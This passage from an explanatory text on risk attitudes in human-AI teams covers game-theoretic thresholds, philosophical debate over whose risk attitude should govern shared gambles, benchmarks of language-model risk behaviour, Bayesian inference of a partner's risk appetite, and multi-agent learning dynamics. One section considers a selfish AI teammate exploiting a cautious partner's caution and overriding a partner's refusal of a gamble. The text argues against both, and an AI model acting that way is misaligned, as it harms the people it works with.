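| Stag hunt: cooperate if the other cooperates with probability of at least | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| One effort is enough: contribute if the other contributes with probability of at most | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
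| Chicken: press if the other yields with probability of at least | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A cautious partner therefore tends to do the work when one player's effort is enough, and to give way when both want the same reward. A selfish teammate that knows this will leave the work to the partner and claim the contested reward.

### Exploiting a partner's caution

Whether a teammate should behave like that depends partly on what the team loses. In this version of Chicken, the two robots earn 6 in total whenever at least one of them yields. Pressing against a cautious partner moves two points from the partner to the teammate without raising the total, and if the partner unexpectedly presses too, the total falls to 0. Yielding guarantees a total of 6 whatever the partner does, so a teammate that wants the highest team reward never has a reason to press in this game.

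The blocked aisle is less clear-cut, because leaving the work to a willing partner avoids duplicated effort. A teammate that weighs both rewards equally should contribute when *p* is at most 0.8, compared with 0.6 for a selfish one. Above 0.8, it can leave the job to its partner without lowering the team's total, but the partner then gets 0.6 each time while the teammate gets 1. Taking turns gives the same total and splits it evenly.

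Bold AI systems can also affect people outside the team. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares them to fast traffic. When cars in Chicago go 20 miles per hour over the limit, driving much more slowly is dangerous, so careful drivers have to go at a speed they consider reckless. Many bold AI agents could put similar pressure on cautious people, who are the majority.

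An AI teammate can reasonably let a cautious partner do the jobs it is happy to do, but it should not make a policy of profiting from that caution, because the partner's losses are part of what the team is trying to avoid. The case for pressing is stronger in bargaining with an opponent, where it is reasonable to think that an AI agent should get the best result for its user and that the user wants it to press. Even there, each user's choice can harm all of them. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) cites an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller about self-driving cars whose owners can choose their ethical settings. Each owner may pick a selfish setting even though everyone would prefer that all cars had a more altruistic one.

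### Whose attitude should govern a shared gamble

Some decisions expose the whole team to the same risk, so dividing the work cannot give each member the amount of risk it wants. Suppose a person and an AI teammate can take a sure gain of 1 for the team or an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 6. A teammate that maximises expected team reward values the gamble at 2 and takes it. A partner with a loss aversion of 2.25 who is otherwise risk-neutral values it at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 6 = −1.75 and prefers the sure 1. The partner would refuse the gamble at any loss aversion above 1.33, so the disagreement does not depend on a precise estimate. More information about the odds would not resolve it either, because the two already agree on them.

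The philosopher Johanna Thoma calls the underlying issue the "moral proxy problem". Artificial agents decide on behalf of people, and it is often unclear which people. An artificial agent may stand in for a low-level agent, such as the user who would otherwise have made the decision, or a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator who determines how thousands of copies behave.

Thoma's main example is a rescue centre that can send a team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Thoma expects that many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and thinks that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer has to settle a hundred such cases at once, always gambling saves 150 people on average instead of 100, and the probability that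 it saves fewer than the safe policy is below 0.5%. For that designer, insisting on the certain rescue looks unreasonable.

Each answer has a drawback. If cars copy their owners' caution, they may be almost certain to cause more deaths overall, and Thoma thinks it unfair to hold designers responsible for that. If a designer makes every system risk-neutral, users have to live with the outcomes of choices they would not have made, in areas where people used to decide for themselves. The neutral policy isn't in a cautious user's interest either, because it leaves the options and odds in that user's own case unchanged and picks the option the user would have refused. Thoma adds that the usual practice of building agents to maximise the expected value of an objective already favours the designer's perspective, though designers rarely defend it on those grounds.

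### How much repetition changes

The case for maximising expected value relies on there being many decisions, and how many it takes depends on the gamble. Thoma also describes a version of the rescue case in which the chance of saving three is only 34%, so the gamble saves 1.02 people on average. Over a hundred such decisions, always gambling would save fewer people than the safe policy about 46% of the time. It would take more than 30,000 decisions to bring that figure below 0.5%.

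The team's gamble lies between the two rescue cases. Over ten rounds, a team that always gambles has a 38% chance of ending up with less than the sure option would give. That chance falls to about 10% over a hundred rounds and is negligible over a thousand. A company that runs thousands of copies of the AI teammate can expect close to the average result, but a partner who faces the gamble once or twice cannot.

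These calculations also assume that the gambles are independent. If a hundred copies of one model misjudge the same market, they will lose together. In the extreme case, a hundred gambles amount to a single bet with an even chance of gaining 1,000 or losing 600. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that automated systems are often correlated. A designer who relies on repetition should check that failures are independent.

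When a partner faces a long series of independent gambles, the two attitudes may lead to the same choice. Suppose the loss-averse partner judges five rounds as a package, by whether the total is a gain or a loss. Losses and gains partly cancel out, and the partner values the package at about 6.1, compared with 5 for taking the sure option five times. It would therefore accept the series even though it would refuse any single round. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the same pattern with a coin toss that pays $1,000 or costs $750. Many people would decline one toss, but more would accept a hundred. They suggest that AI agents, by increasing the number of decisions, could lead even cautious people to behave more like expected-value maximisers.

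The teammate can instead show its partner the likely results of the whole series and ask for one decision about it, which seems better than imposing neutrality round by round. Some partners will still refuse, perhaps for the good reason that they could not survive a run of early losses.

### Deferring to the partner

The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that someone who chooses for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote her example of a driver who finds that the back seatbelts in a carpool are broken. The driver would need the passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to repair the belts and arrive late, even if all of them would have preferred to take the risk.

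Under this principle, the teammate should choose the sure 1 over the team's gamble if it knows the partner is loss-averse, and probably also if it knows nothing about the partner. It should choose the gamble only if it knows the partner would accept it.

Clatterbuck and colleagues question the default to caution. A financial planner who is more cautious than the client protects the client from losses but also takes away a chance of high returns, which the client can reasonably complain about. Assuming that losses matter more than missed gains is already risk-averse. They illustrate the trade-off with an investment firm's hypothetical figures for 1970 to 2014, in which $10,000 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and about $892,000 in an aggressive one. The worst loss was 14% in the conservative portfolio and 44% in the aggressive one, so neither is the obvious default for a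 client whose risk appetite is unknown.

Buchak (2026) has since given the principle a broader basis, arguing in a conference talk that making a risky choice for one person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among several. If we treat the person's possible futures as different people, concern for the worst-off becomes concern for the worst outcome. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), also by Thoma, points out a difficulty with an earlier argument of this kind. If fairness to possible future selves justifies caution when we do not know someone's attitude to risk, it is unclear why fairness should stop mattering once we do.

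The two main arguments for deferring to a partner's known attitude to risk are that it helps determine which gambles are in the partner's interest, and that overriding it fails to respect their autonomy. Thoma argues that both depend on what an attitude to risk is. Suppose a patient must choose between a treatment that will certainly shorten their life by two years and one with a 10% chance of shortening it by eighteen. The second shortens life by less on average, 1.8 years, but the patient prefers the first. The doctor chooses the second anyway, and the patient loses no years. If the patient was cautious only in order to live longer, they got everything they wanted, but if they also cared about not being exposed to the risk, the doctor denied them that despite the good result.

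Respect for autonomy might require deference even in the first case, but Thoma doubts it. If someone habitually takes the left of two identical heads of lettuce, a friend shopping for them does them no wrong by taking the one on the right. A cautious person may also be glad to have a more daring representative. These points weaken the general argument for deference, but they hardly justify a teammate in ignoring a partner who has clearly refused a gamble, because that refusal is a decision about the particular gamble and not just a trait.

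The philosopher Luc Bovens argues that people who choose for others are allowed to be more cautious than those others would be, because they would feel responsible for a bad outcome. Thoma replies that if the choice of attitude really belongs to the decision-maker, it is hard to see why only extra caution should be allowed and not extra boldness. Bovens's argument is even weaker for an AI teammate, which may not feel responsible. But the people who build or deploy it may, and Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers can rightly set outer limits on the risks it takes. For example, an owner who likes to drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit is not entitled to a car that does the same.

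Most of this literature concerns one person choosing for another, while a team's gamble also affects the teammate or the people it works for. If a cautious person and a bold one share the result, nobody can defer to both. A fixed rule of caution can also fail, because it can block a gamble that every member wants. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, similarly objects that Buchak's theory of how to weigh different people's interests leads to choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational individuals. For a small team, the most defensible rule is probably to give the most weight to whoever would bear the loss. In the example, a partner who would have to cover the 6 should be able to refuse, while an AI teammate that loses nothing has a weak claim to insist on the gamble.

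### What language models do by default

Current language models differ in how they handle risk when choosing for a person. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and varied the sure amount to find where each model switched. On their scale, a risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5 tokens, and a lower number means more caution. They told the models that the tokens would go to the model itself, to another AI or to a human whose preferences the model should estimate.

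Five of the nine models changed their choices depending on who would benefit, and all five were most cautious, or tied for most cautious, when choosing for a human. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 for itself and 7.98 for a human, and Kimi K3 at 9.60 and 7.76. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 regardless of who benefited. When each token was worth $10 to the human, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 also became more cautious, but GPT-5.6 Sol still did not change.

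The prompts did not describe anyone's attitude to risk, so none of these models was deferring to a particular person. The cautious ones were applying a guess about people in general. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that models' attitudes fall in a narrow band near the human average, while people range from extreme caution to great boldness. A model that keeps its default attitude would therefore suit typical partners reasonably well but serve very cautious or very bold ones badly.

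A model's behaviour with small stakes may also be a poor guide to its behaviour with large ones. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, the share of that value that Claude Sonnet 5 would give up for certainty rose from about 10% to 24%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from zero to about 8%. A team that tries out an AI teammate on minor decisions could therefore find it more cautious than expected on major ones.

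To defer to a partner, a model needs to know the partner's preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) starts from the problem that people cannot fully articulate theirs. It compares a person's written description of their attitude to risk with a record of their past choices between lotteries, as ways of conveying that attitude to an AI agent.

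## Inferring a partner's risk appetite from its behaviour

When a partner has not described its attitude to risk, a teammate can try to infer it from the partner's choices, using Bayes' rule to work out how much each choice should change its opinion. The teammate lists the possible types of partner and gives each a starting probability, called a prior. It then multiplies each prior by the chance that a partner of that type would have made the same choice, and rescales the results to add up to 1. These updated probabilities are called posteriors.

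Suppose the partner may be cautious, neutral or bold, with a prior of one third each, and that these types would take a certain gamble with chances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The chances that each type would take it twice are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.8² = 0.64. Because the priors are equal, dividing each of these by their total, 0.74, gives the probability of each type after the partner has taken the gamble twice. The table also shows the chance that the partner will take the same gamble next time, averaged over the three types.

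| Observed so far | Cautious | Neutral | Bold | Chance of taking the next gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| One gamble taken | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Two gambles taken | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| One gamble refused | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Two gambles refused | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The last column matters most to the teammate. If the partner joined a stag hunt as often as it took this gamble, a teammate with a cooperation threshold of 0.7 would play safe after seeing the partner take the gamble once and cooperate after seeing it twice. A teammate that assumed the partner was the most likely type would put the chance of it joining the hunt at 0.8 after the first gamble, and would cooperate too early.

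Refusals are less informative here. They quickly make it unlikely that the partner is bold, but neutral partners refuse this gamble almost as often as cautious ones (70% of the time against 90%). The teammate would need to see twelve refusals in a row to be 95% sure that the partner is cautious. If neutral partners refused the gamble 30% of the time and cautious ones 80%, three refusals would be about enough. A teammate that can choose what to offer should therefore pick gambles that the remaining types accept at very different rates.

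The method has two weaknesses that more data will not fix. If the teammate gives a type a prior of zero, no evidence can raise it. Multiplying the probabilities of the partner's choices also assumes that those choices are independent given its type. If a partner refuses five times because it misread the instructions once, the method counts five pieces of evidence when there is only one.

### Where the chances come from

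The chances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 have to come from a model of how each type chooses. A common model, which roboticists call noisily rational, makes the chance of an action proportional to exp(*θ* × score), where the score is the action's expected reward and *θ* controls how reliably the partner picks the better option. At *θ* = 0 the partner chooses at random.

We can score gambles differently for each type by replacing the expected reward with the entropic risk measure. Suppose a partner acting alone chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble with equal chances of 5 and −5. The gamble scores about −2.2 for a cautious partner with *t* = 0.2, 0 for a neutral one and 2.2 for a bold one with *t* = −0.2. With *θ* = 1, the three types take the gamble with probabilities of about 0.04, 0.27 and 0.76. After seeing a partner take it twice, a teammate would put the probability that the partner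 is bold at 89%. With *θ* = 0.2, choices are much noisier, and the same evidence would give only 49%. A teammate that underestimates the noise in its partner's choices will therefore draw strong conclusions from choices that were due to chance.

Kwon and colleagues showed why the score matters as well as the noise. When the score is expected reward, the noisily rational model can never assign the worse option a probability above 50%. Yet most people chose the worse option in the low-risk version of the yellow-light study described earlier. The researchers fitted this model and one based on cumulative prospect theory to people's answers, then measured how far each model's predictions were from those answers. On a logarithmic scale where lower is better, prospect theory averaged −5.7 and the simpler model −3.3. Prospect theory's advantage came entirely from cases where people chose the worse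 option. When the light was 95% likely to turn red, so that stopping was the right choice, the two models were about equally accurate.

A second task tested whether better predictions help a robot collaborate. A person and a robot arm stacked cups into one of two towers. The stable tower always stood and earned 20 points. The unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most of the 50 people who answered an online version preferred the stable tower. In the laboratory, ten people who built towers with the arm chose the stable one in 75% of trials. A robot that predicted they would maximise their average score kept reaching for the wrong cup and getting in their way. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. They also rated that robot as more efficient, though their overall preference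 for it was not quite statistically significant.

The average difference between the towers was only one point, which makes this a favourable case for modelling risk. When Kwon and colleagues asked drivers about options whose expected rewards were far apart, they chose the better option in 93% of trials. A teammate gains little from a detailed model of its partner's caution when one option is clearly better.

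Copying the parameters from the 1992 experiments on prospect theory would also be a mistake. If a collapsed tower scores nothing, those parameters exaggerate the 20% chance of success and give the unstable tower a value of about 15.7 and the stable one about 14.0, which predicts the opposite of what most participants did. Kwon and colleagues avoided this by fitting the parameters to choices made in the task itself, but they fitted one model to the whole group rather than one to each person. A robot that always predicted the typical choice would still have been wrong in a quarter of the laboratory trials.

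### Adapting to an unknown partner

In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) consider an agent that does not know its partner's risk attitude in advance. Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what others believe and want, and their framework adds the partner's distorted view of risk. They outline how to build such partner models in a short paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025).

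The construction begins with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate *Q* of how much total reward each action will bring from each situation. An action may lead to several next situations. For each one, the agent adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows, which gives a target. An ordinary learner that knows the probabilities averages these targets and moves *Q* a small step towards the average. Smith and Zhang replace the average with the value that prospect theory gives to the same targets and probabilities:

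*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*ρ* − *Q*)

Here *ρ* is the prospect-theory value and *α* is the step size. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of a target of 5 and a 10% chance of −5, and its current *Q* is 2. The average target is 4, so an ordinary learner with *α* = 0.1 raises *Q* to 2.2. With the 1992 parameters, *ρ* is only about 1.36, so the risk-sensitive learner lowers *Q* to about 1.94. The values of later situations are already distorted in the same way, so a small bias can grow over a long plan.

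This update covers one agent's view of risk, but the partner's choice also depends on what it expects the teammate to do. Smith and Zhang model this dependence with level-*k* quantal response. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 player, and so on up to level *k*. The limit avoids assuming that people can reason about each other endlessly. "Quantal" means that players choose better actions more often but not always, as in the noisily rational model.

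Smith and Zhang run this procedure over a range of prospect-theory parameters, which gives them policies for many kinds of partner without first collecting data from people. Each policy gives the probability that a partner of that type would take a given action, which is the likelihood used in Bayes' rule. In simulations with partners of unknown risk sensitivity, an agent with a risk-sensitive theory of mind coordinated better than one that assumed its partner was rational. The team also performed better, and its behaviour was more predictable and closer to the partner's risk preferences.

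Tests with simulated partners probably overstate how well an agent can infer risk appetite, because a model of choice generates the partners' behaviour, and people may not fit any of the models the agent considers. A partner's depth of reasoning can also look like an attitude to risk. In simulations of two agents trying to avoid a collision, Tian and colleagues found that risk-neutral level-2 agents behaved more conservatively because they expected aggressive level-1 opponents. When the researchers added prospect theory, the level-2 agents overestimated how often a level-1 agent would yield, so they waited less and collided. An observer who didn't know what the agents expected could have taken the first group for cautious and the second for bold.

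### Why a safe choice does not reveal its cause

Expectations cause the same difficulty in a stag hunt. Two partners from the earlier examples stay with the small boxes. The cautious, selfish one (*t* = 0.2) thinks the teammate is 80% likely to cooperate, and the neutral, selfish one puts the chance at 60%. Two risk-neutral partners who give both rewards equal weight also stay with the small boxes, one because it puts the chance at 30%, just below its threshold of 0.35, and the other because it cannot lift the crate.

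All four partners play safe every time under these conditions, so seeing a safe choice multiplies all four probabilities by the same number and doesn't change the teammate's beliefs. Seeing a hundred safe choices wouldn't change them either. To tell the partners apart, the teammate has to change the conditions. The next table shows what each partner would do in three other situations if it chose without errors.

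| Partner | Solo gamble: 80% chance of 5, otherwise −5, against a certain 2 | Teammate is already waiting at the crate | Can pay 1 to save the teammate a loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and selfish | Refuses | Joins | Refuses |
| Doubtful | Accepts | Joins | Pays |
| Selfish | Accepts | Joins | Refuses |
| Unable | Accepts | Does not join | Pays |

The solo gamble has the same odds and rewards that the cautious partner sees in the joint task, but its outcome does not depend on the teammate, so neither doubt about the teammate nor concern for them affects the decision. If the partner knows and believes the odds, a refusal suggests caution.

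What people do alone may be a poor guide to what they do together. In *Risk-Taking Behavior in Human-Robot Teams*, Wille, Wiese and Pérez-Osorio (2026) used an adapted balloon task, in which pushing for a higher score risks bursting the balloon. Participants took more risk when they interacted with a humanoid robot than when they played alone. Competing with the robot led to fewer bursts and higher scores, while collaborating with it increased risk without a similar benefit. In *Age Trends in Cooperative and Competitive Decision Making During Adolescence*, Milic compared the choices of 827 people aged 9 to 48 in a stag hunt, a competitive game and a lottery, and found that risky choices rose with age specifically in the cooperative game. A model calibrated only on lotteries would miss that change. An AI teammate should therefore treat a partner's solo gambles as one piece of evidence about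 joint risk, and use a choice model with enough noise to reflect the loose connection between the two.

Repeated play helps because a partner's doubts should respond to the teammate's conduct. Suppose a partner starts with a 60% estimate that the teammate will cooperate, weighted as if it came from ten earlier encounters, six of them cooperative, and updates it after each new encounter. If the teammate keeps cooperating, a neutral, selfish partner will be ready to join after four rounds, while a partner with the same starting estimate and *t* = 0.2 will need more than twenty. The teammate can therefore learn about the partner's risk appetite from the delay, but only if it has some idea of the partner's starting estimate.

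This test also loses a lot of reward. Each lone trip to the crate brings −5 instead of 2, so four trips lose 28, which would take the pair ten rounds of successful cooperation to recover. If the teammate plays safe instead, a partner that has watched it stay with the small boxes has good reason to do the same, even if it is bold, so the partner's safe choices soon provide almost no evidence of its attitude to risk.

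Asking a partner about its reasons often takes less effort than inferring them from its behaviour. The teammate can ask how likely the partner thinks the teammate is to come, whether the partner can lift the crate, and which of two risky outcomes it would prefer. The answers may be mistaken or strategic, but each directly addresses a different possible cause of the behaviour. The evidence described earlier also suggests that people's accounts of their own attitudes to risk are more stable than their choices in games.

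Learning from people's answers also requires a model of how they choose. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that learn what people want from comparisons between uncertain outcomes, such as routes with a small chance of a collision. A learner that assumes people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities can mistake a strong reaction to a rare event for a different goal. In preliminary experiments with risk-sensitive users, a learner based on prospect theory inferred their preferences with substantially lower regret, meaning that its mistakes lost less reward.

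### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

A partner's inability should be considered separately from its preferences because it calls for a very different response. A person who always leaves a bulky object to the robot may prefer that division of labour or may be unable to carry the object. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate a method for estimating what a partner can do.

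The method represents a partner as a list of abilities, each either present or absent, such as being able to pick up things in the kitchen. After a task, the agent draws 500 such lists at random, predicts how the team would have done the task under each one, and keeps those whose predictions are close enough to what happened. If most of the remaining lists mark an ability as present, the agent concludes that the partner has it and plans the next task accordingly. This approximates Bayes' rule when the probability of the observed behaviour is too hard to calculate exactly.

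In a simulated household with twenty abilities, the estimates were almost free of error after five tasks. An optimistic agent that always assumed a fully able partner never corrected its mistake, and a pessimistic agent that assumed the partner had only the abilities it had already shown learned more slowly than the method. Better estimates also improved the division of labour. When the partner could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom, simulated corrections fell from about 75% of the robot's planned actions to less than 5%.

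Results were more mixed in a cooking game with simulated partners. By the end, the method misjudged about two of a partner's ten abilities, and it assigned fewer jobs that the partner could not do. But for two of the three partner types, the share of actions that the partner had to correct hardly changed. There were many equally good ways to prepare a dish, so the agent could not predict a partner's actions just from knowing its abilities.

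The inference was harder still with human partners. Fifteen participants each played fifteen rounds with some of their actions blocked, so the researchers knew which abilities each person had. The original method compared each person's behaviour with one predicted course of events. It often found no match and got between 46% and 75% of the abilities wrong, when random guessing would get half wrong. A revised version compared the behaviour with up to fifty plans for each list of abilities. This cut the errors to between 27% and 39%, which is still an unreliable basis for deciding that someone is incapable.

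The method also assumes that the agent knows the partner's goal and preferences. If the agent doesn't know that a partner is cautious, and the partner could lift the crate but never tries, the method might well record the caution as a missing ability. Tisnikar and colleagues suggest estimating abilities and preferences together in future work. Until then, a teammate can treat success as stronger evidence than inaction, because one successful lift rules out inability, while a refusal to try could reflect either caution or inability. A trial lift with nothing at stake would distinguish the two, since a cautious partner would have no reason to avoid it.

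### What a wrong model costs

Smith and Zhang's companion study, *What if I'm wrong?* (2025), measured the damage when a robot misjudges its partner's attitude to risk. The robot assumed its partner was either cautious or bold, and the partner actually was one or the other, which gave four combinations. Before the experiment, the researchers trained one robot policy to work with a range of cautious partners and another with a range of bold ones. They ran the comparison with simulated partners and with people. Each person played seven games in which they and the robot pursued a target together at some risk.

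Researchers can choose a simulated partner's risk attitude but not a real person's, so Smith and Zhang used the threat of a penalty to influence how participants behaved. They told some participants that they faced a high chance of a large penalty, to make them act cautiously, and told others that the chance was low and the penalty small, to make them act boldly. They excluded eight people who did not behave as intended and analysed the other 38.

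With the wrong model, teams earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, in simulation and with people. Games took longer and the human became harder to predict. People also rated the robot as less trustworthy, and their trust declined over time. Compared with the correct model, the wrong one led teams to take more risks when the human was cautious and fewer when the human was bold. This is probably because a robot that expects a bold partner heads for the risky option and leaves a cautious person to follow or abandon it, while one that expects caution gives a bold person too little support.

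The manipulation changed what people believed about the odds rather than how much they disliked a given risk. Two people with the same attitude to risk would act differently if one expected a larger penalty. The study is therefore better evidence about the harm from wrongly predicting cautious or bold behaviour than about the harm from misreading a personality trait. Excluding people who did not comply also made the two groups more distinct than partners would be in ordinary life.

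The robot's assumption was also fixed, so the results show what happens when a wrong guess goes uncorrected. An agent that kept updating its belief might recover after a game or two. Some evidence suggests that updating during an interaction works with people, although for a different trait. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), a robot inferred how willing each person was to follow its help in a game with a series of decisions. In user studies, this approach improved the team's performance and people's trust in the robot.

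### Acting while uncertain

The study compared right guesses with wrong ones but did not include a robot that assumed neutrality, so it cannot settle when a personalised model is worth the risk. A small calculation helps. Suppose a team earns 10 if the robot correctly plans for a cautious or a bold partner, 4 if it plans for the wrong one, and 8 if it uses a neutral plan with either. A guess that is right with probability *q* earns 10*q* + 4(1 − *q*) on average, which is at least 8 only when *q* is two thirds or more. In general, the guess has to be right with a probability of at least

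(neutral − wrong) / (right − wrong).

The threshold for cooperating has the same form as the threshold for personalising, because both are gambles on the partner. Playing safe replaces the neutral plan as the alternative.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how well the observed behaviour distinguishes bold partners from cautious ones. If a bold partner takes a gamble 80% of the time and a cautious one 10%, a single choice raises confidence above two thirds, whichever way the partner chooses. If the figures are 60% and 40%, which may be more realistic for a gamble unrelated to the task, one choice gives a confidence of only 60%, and two matching choices raise it to 69%. A neutral plan is therefore safer early in a partnership, when the evidence comes from a different activity, or when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. Kwon and colleagues add that a robot with little data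 may fit their prospect-theory model to noise, because that model has more parameters than the noisily rational one.

A neutral model can still be badly wrong. In the cup-stacking task, it predicted the wrong tower in three quarters of the laboratory trials. When people in similar situations are known to be cautious, a prior based on their behaviour is a better starting point than a neutral model, and the teammate can revise it as it observes the partner's own choices. A neutral model is easier to defend when nothing is known about similar partners, or when one option is so much better than the other that nearly everyone would choose it.

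The teammate can act without first picking a type by averaging the results of each action over all the types, as in the last column of the first table. After seeing the partner take one gamble, it put the chance of cooperation at 62% and would play safe for a reward of 2. If it could see one more gamble before deciding, there would be a 62% chance that the partner would take it. That would raise the estimate to 73% and make cooperating worth about 2.3. The extra observation is worth about 0.18 for a single hunt, which would justify a quick question, especially if the pair will hunt together many times, but not a long delay.

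Some actions also keep both possibilities open with little loss. A robot arm can begin with a cup that fits either tower, if there is one, and a warehouse robot can wait where it can still reach both the crate and the small boxes. Smith and Zhang plan to make robots account for uncertainty in their model of the partner and use that model to explain a bad outcome after a wrong guess. An explanation such as "I went ahead because I expected you to take the risk" could help repair trust, and it would let the partner correct the robot's estimate before the next attempt.

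## How a learner's own caution or optimism affects joint risk-taking

So far, the partner has had a fixed attitude to risk that the teammate had to discover and respond to. But many AI agents learn alongside a partner that is still learning too. An agent's own caution or optimism then affects how it reacts to early failures, and those reactions help decide whether the pair ever learns to cooperate.

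### Why pairs drift to the safe option

Suppose two robots start learning the stag hunt by choosing at random. Each finds the other at the crate half the time, so going there earns 0 on average. The small boxes earn 2, so both robots learn to prefer them. Each robot's exploration lowers the other's reward just as real unreliability would. By the time they explore less, they have already learned to avoid the crate. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues (2017), in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a pull towards joint behaviour that is robust but worse than the best available.

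In a single stag hunt, a learner's policy is just its probability of cooperating, *x*. If the other agent cooperates with probability *q*, the learner's expected reward is *x*(10*q* − 5) + 2(1 − *x*), which has slope 10*q* − 7 in *x*. A policy-gradient method changes *x* in proportion to this slope. The table shows the drift, update by update, for two pairs with a step size of 0.05. Both members of a pair start with the same probability of cooperating.

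| Starting probability | Slope | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | +1 | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| 0.60 | −1 | 0.55 | 0.475 |

Each agent's update gives the other more reason to cooperate above the threshold of 0.7 and more reason to play safe below it. The second step is larger than the first in both rows because the other agent has also updated.

Two agents can also start on opposite sides of the threshold. With small steps, they learn to cooperate if their starting probabilities add up to more than 1.4. This happens 18% of the time if all starting values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. In half of those cases, one agent starts below the threshold and the more willing agent brings it above.

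Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, prove an upper limit on the chance of success for this kind of learning. The limit is 51% for the payoffs used here. In their own example, a player gets 4 for hunting together, 3 for deserting a hunter and 1 if both play safe. The limit is then 27% if a lone hunter loses 5 and 2% if it loses 100. They also tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method that restricts how far the policy can move in one update. PPO rarely found the joint hunt, and it succeeded less often as the lone hunter's loss grew.

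Agents can drift towards the safe choice even when the risk is small. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of PPO agents on a five-by-five grid. Hunting the stag together gave each agent a reward of 25, gathering a plant gave 2, and meeting the stag alone gave −1. Based on the payoffs alone, hunting is the better choice if the partner's chance of hunting is above about 0.12. The researchers tested eight versions of the game, varying where the agents and the stag started and how the stag moved. In three of the four versions with a randomly moving stag, the agents almost always foraged, for a combined reward of about 4 instead of 50. When the stag walked towards the nearest agent, they mostly learned to hunt.

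A likely reason is that both agents have to reach the stag's square at the same time, which beginners seldom manage when the stag wanders. To a learner, a partner that heads for the stag but arrives late is as unreliable as one that never hunts it. The threshold in the payoff table can therefore make a task look much easier to learn than it is.

An agent's attitude to risk shifts the boundary between the two outcomes. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies a population whose members revise their actions one at a time. Each member usually picks the action that scores best under the entropic risk measure, given the population's current mix of actions, but occasionally makes a mistake. When mistakes are rare, the population spends nearly all its time in whichever outcome takes more mistakes to leave.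 With a threshold of 0.7, leaving the safe outcome takes mistakes by about 70% of the population, while leaving the cooperative one takes only about 30%, so risk-neutral agents end up playing safe.

Boldness reverses this result once it pushes the threshold below one half. In our stag hunt that happens at about *t* = −0.18, so a population as bold as the partner with *t* = −0.2 would favour cooperation, though only just. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that in many games with more than two actions, sufficiently bold populations also select the outcome with the highest payoff, while sufficiently cautious ones select the outcome with the best worst case. These results describe the very long run. In a population of 100 with *t* = −0.2, about 48 agents must still make the same mistake before the others correct it for the population to leave the safe outcome, so a single training run might never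 reach cooperation.

### Learning more from success than from failure

The earliest remedies made learners give less weight, or none, to bad results. Distributed Q-learning ignores worse-than-expected results, so its estimate of an action's value never falls. Hysteretic Q-learning (2007) updates its estimate *Q* as ordinary Q-learning does, but takes smaller steps down than up. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places it between ordinary Q-learning, where the two step sizes are equal, and the distributed version.

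The effect on the cooperation threshold is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the downward step size divided by the upward one. The estimate for cooperating settles where the average upward and downward movements cancel:

*q*(5 − *Q*) = *r*(1 − *q*)(*Q* + 5)

The learner is indifferent when *Q* = 2, which gives 3*q* = 7*r*(1 − *q*) and a threshold of 7*r*/(3 + 7*r*). An ordinary learner has *r* = 1 and a threshold of 0.7. With *r* = 0.1, the threshold is only 0.19. If the partner is still choosing at random, this learner values cooperation at about 4.1, although cooperation earns 0 on average. The learner therefore keeps returning to the crate, which gives the partner a chance to learn that going there is worthwhile.

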